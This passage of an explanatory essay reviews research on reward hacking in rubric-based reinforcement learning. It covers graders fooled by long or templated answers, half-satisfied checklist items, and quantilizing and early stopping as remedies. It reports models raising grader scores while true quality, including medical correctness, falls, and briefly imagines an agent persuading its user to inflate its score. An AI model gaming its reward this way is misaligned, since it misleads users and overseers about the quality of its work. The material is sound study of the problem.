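Random error alone would not explain the fall. If an estimate is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of any lead in the estimate is real. The agent gets less than it expected, but a higher estimate still means a better action on average. Gao and colleagues therefore inferred that the noise had a different shape or that something besides noise contributed to the fall. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains why the shape matters. If extreme errors are rarer than extremely good actions, harder optimization keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common,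 harder optimization first stops helping and then does harm. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a systematic part to the error, such as a grader's preference for long or flattering answers. Training can raise the score by increasing that part while the true quality stays the same or falls.

The same rise and fall appears with checklists. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on medical checklists, with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini as grader. Every 20 steps, that grader and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training grader climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the score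 from the stronger grader fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A fixed bias can't explain why one score fell while the other rose, because it would have shifted a grader's scores by the same amount throughout training. The stronger grader might have made errors that changed during training, but Yang and colleagues also found that the model's answers had become more alike and more like templates.

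### A better grader and the same checklist

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated a grader's mistakes from faults in the checklist. They trained models with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three leading models check the results. At each stage, they measured the share of newly credited checklist items that all three checkers rejected. With the weak grader, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

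The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both graders made similar kinds. In about a third of cases, an item required two things and the grader gave credit when only one was present. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining several reward models reduces the damage from optimization if they are suitably different, but the damage persists if they share errors. Combining graders that tend to treat "A and B" as "A" may therefore not correct the mistake.

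Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the medical model trained with the strong grader. When the three checkers used the checklist, they preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90 per cent of the checklists' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9 per cent to checking whether it was correct or to things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in a medical answer is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or long-winded.

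The rule for combining items can cause the same problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the weighted sum before training any model on it, by editing answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. After training, the model replied to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the criteria physicians had written for the case. A version whose answers were 42 per cent shorter did about as badly on the physicians' criteria, so length was not the main cause.

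A better grader can reduce the first kind of failure, in which the agent has the wrong number for the right condition. It can't fix a checklist that omits relevance, or a sum in which a list of facts can make up for missing advice. In neither case did anyone maximize the true degree to which an answer satisfied the speaker's intention, so these experiments don't show that doing so would be a mistake. They couldn't have shown this, because they used other models' scores as the standard.

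The sleeping cat raises a different kind of objection, because there the agent knew the true degree of "small" and still chose badly. A maximizer could avoid this by defining the degree more broadly, to cover everything the speaker cares about. But the vague instruction would then be only one clue among many to what she wants, and somebody would have to supply the other information about her preferences. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective over outcomes will do disastrously unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences.

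### Optimizing less

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* includes an example in which answers with high scores are usually good, but the answer with the highest score is not.

 The paper (2026) imagines a model that can give three answers to a prompt.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
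| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature that the third answer has a lot of. An agent that picks the highest-scoring answer always gives the third, which is the worst. It could instead use quantilizing, described by Dima and colleagues, and choose at random from the best-scoring part of the answers it would ordinarily give.

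| Rule | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Give any answer, as often as the model ordinarily would | 0.74 |
| Choose at random from the best-scoring half | 0.88 |
| Choose at random from the best-scoring tenth | 0.80 |
| Choose the highest score | 0.40 |

If the score had equalled the true acceptability, choosing the action with the highest score would have given 0.9, and choosing from the best half would have given 0.894. So the cautious rule does almost as well here when the estimate is right, and much better when it is wrong. It would do less well if good answers were rare, because it rarely picks anything far from what the agent usually does.

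Somebody still has to choose the fraction of top-ranked actions to sample from, such as a half or a tenth. *Embedded Agency* (2019) counts it as an advantage that quantilizing doesn't require us to trust every action. It also notes another weakness, which is that an agent that quantilizes has no particular reason to keep doing so when it improves itself or to pass the method on when it builds another agent.

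Stopping early is another way to optimize less. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, the stronger grader's score peaked at 67.5 per cent near step 200 and averaged 50.4 per cent between steps 400 and 600. Their remedy was to ignore a random half of the checklist at each step, which raised the later average to 57.4 per cent. Stopping at the peak would have been better still, but finding the peak required the stronger grader, which cost twenty times as much to run.

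Marklund and colleagues likewise prove that, under their conditions, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids disaster and produces valuable results. Their conditions include a vast range of outcomes, almost all of them far worse for the designer than the results of an agent acting at random. A playroom with four balls has no such range, and the worst an agent with a bad estimate can do there is bring a beach ball. An agent that can repaint the balls, or persuade the speaker to call a beach ball small, has many more ways to raise the degree.
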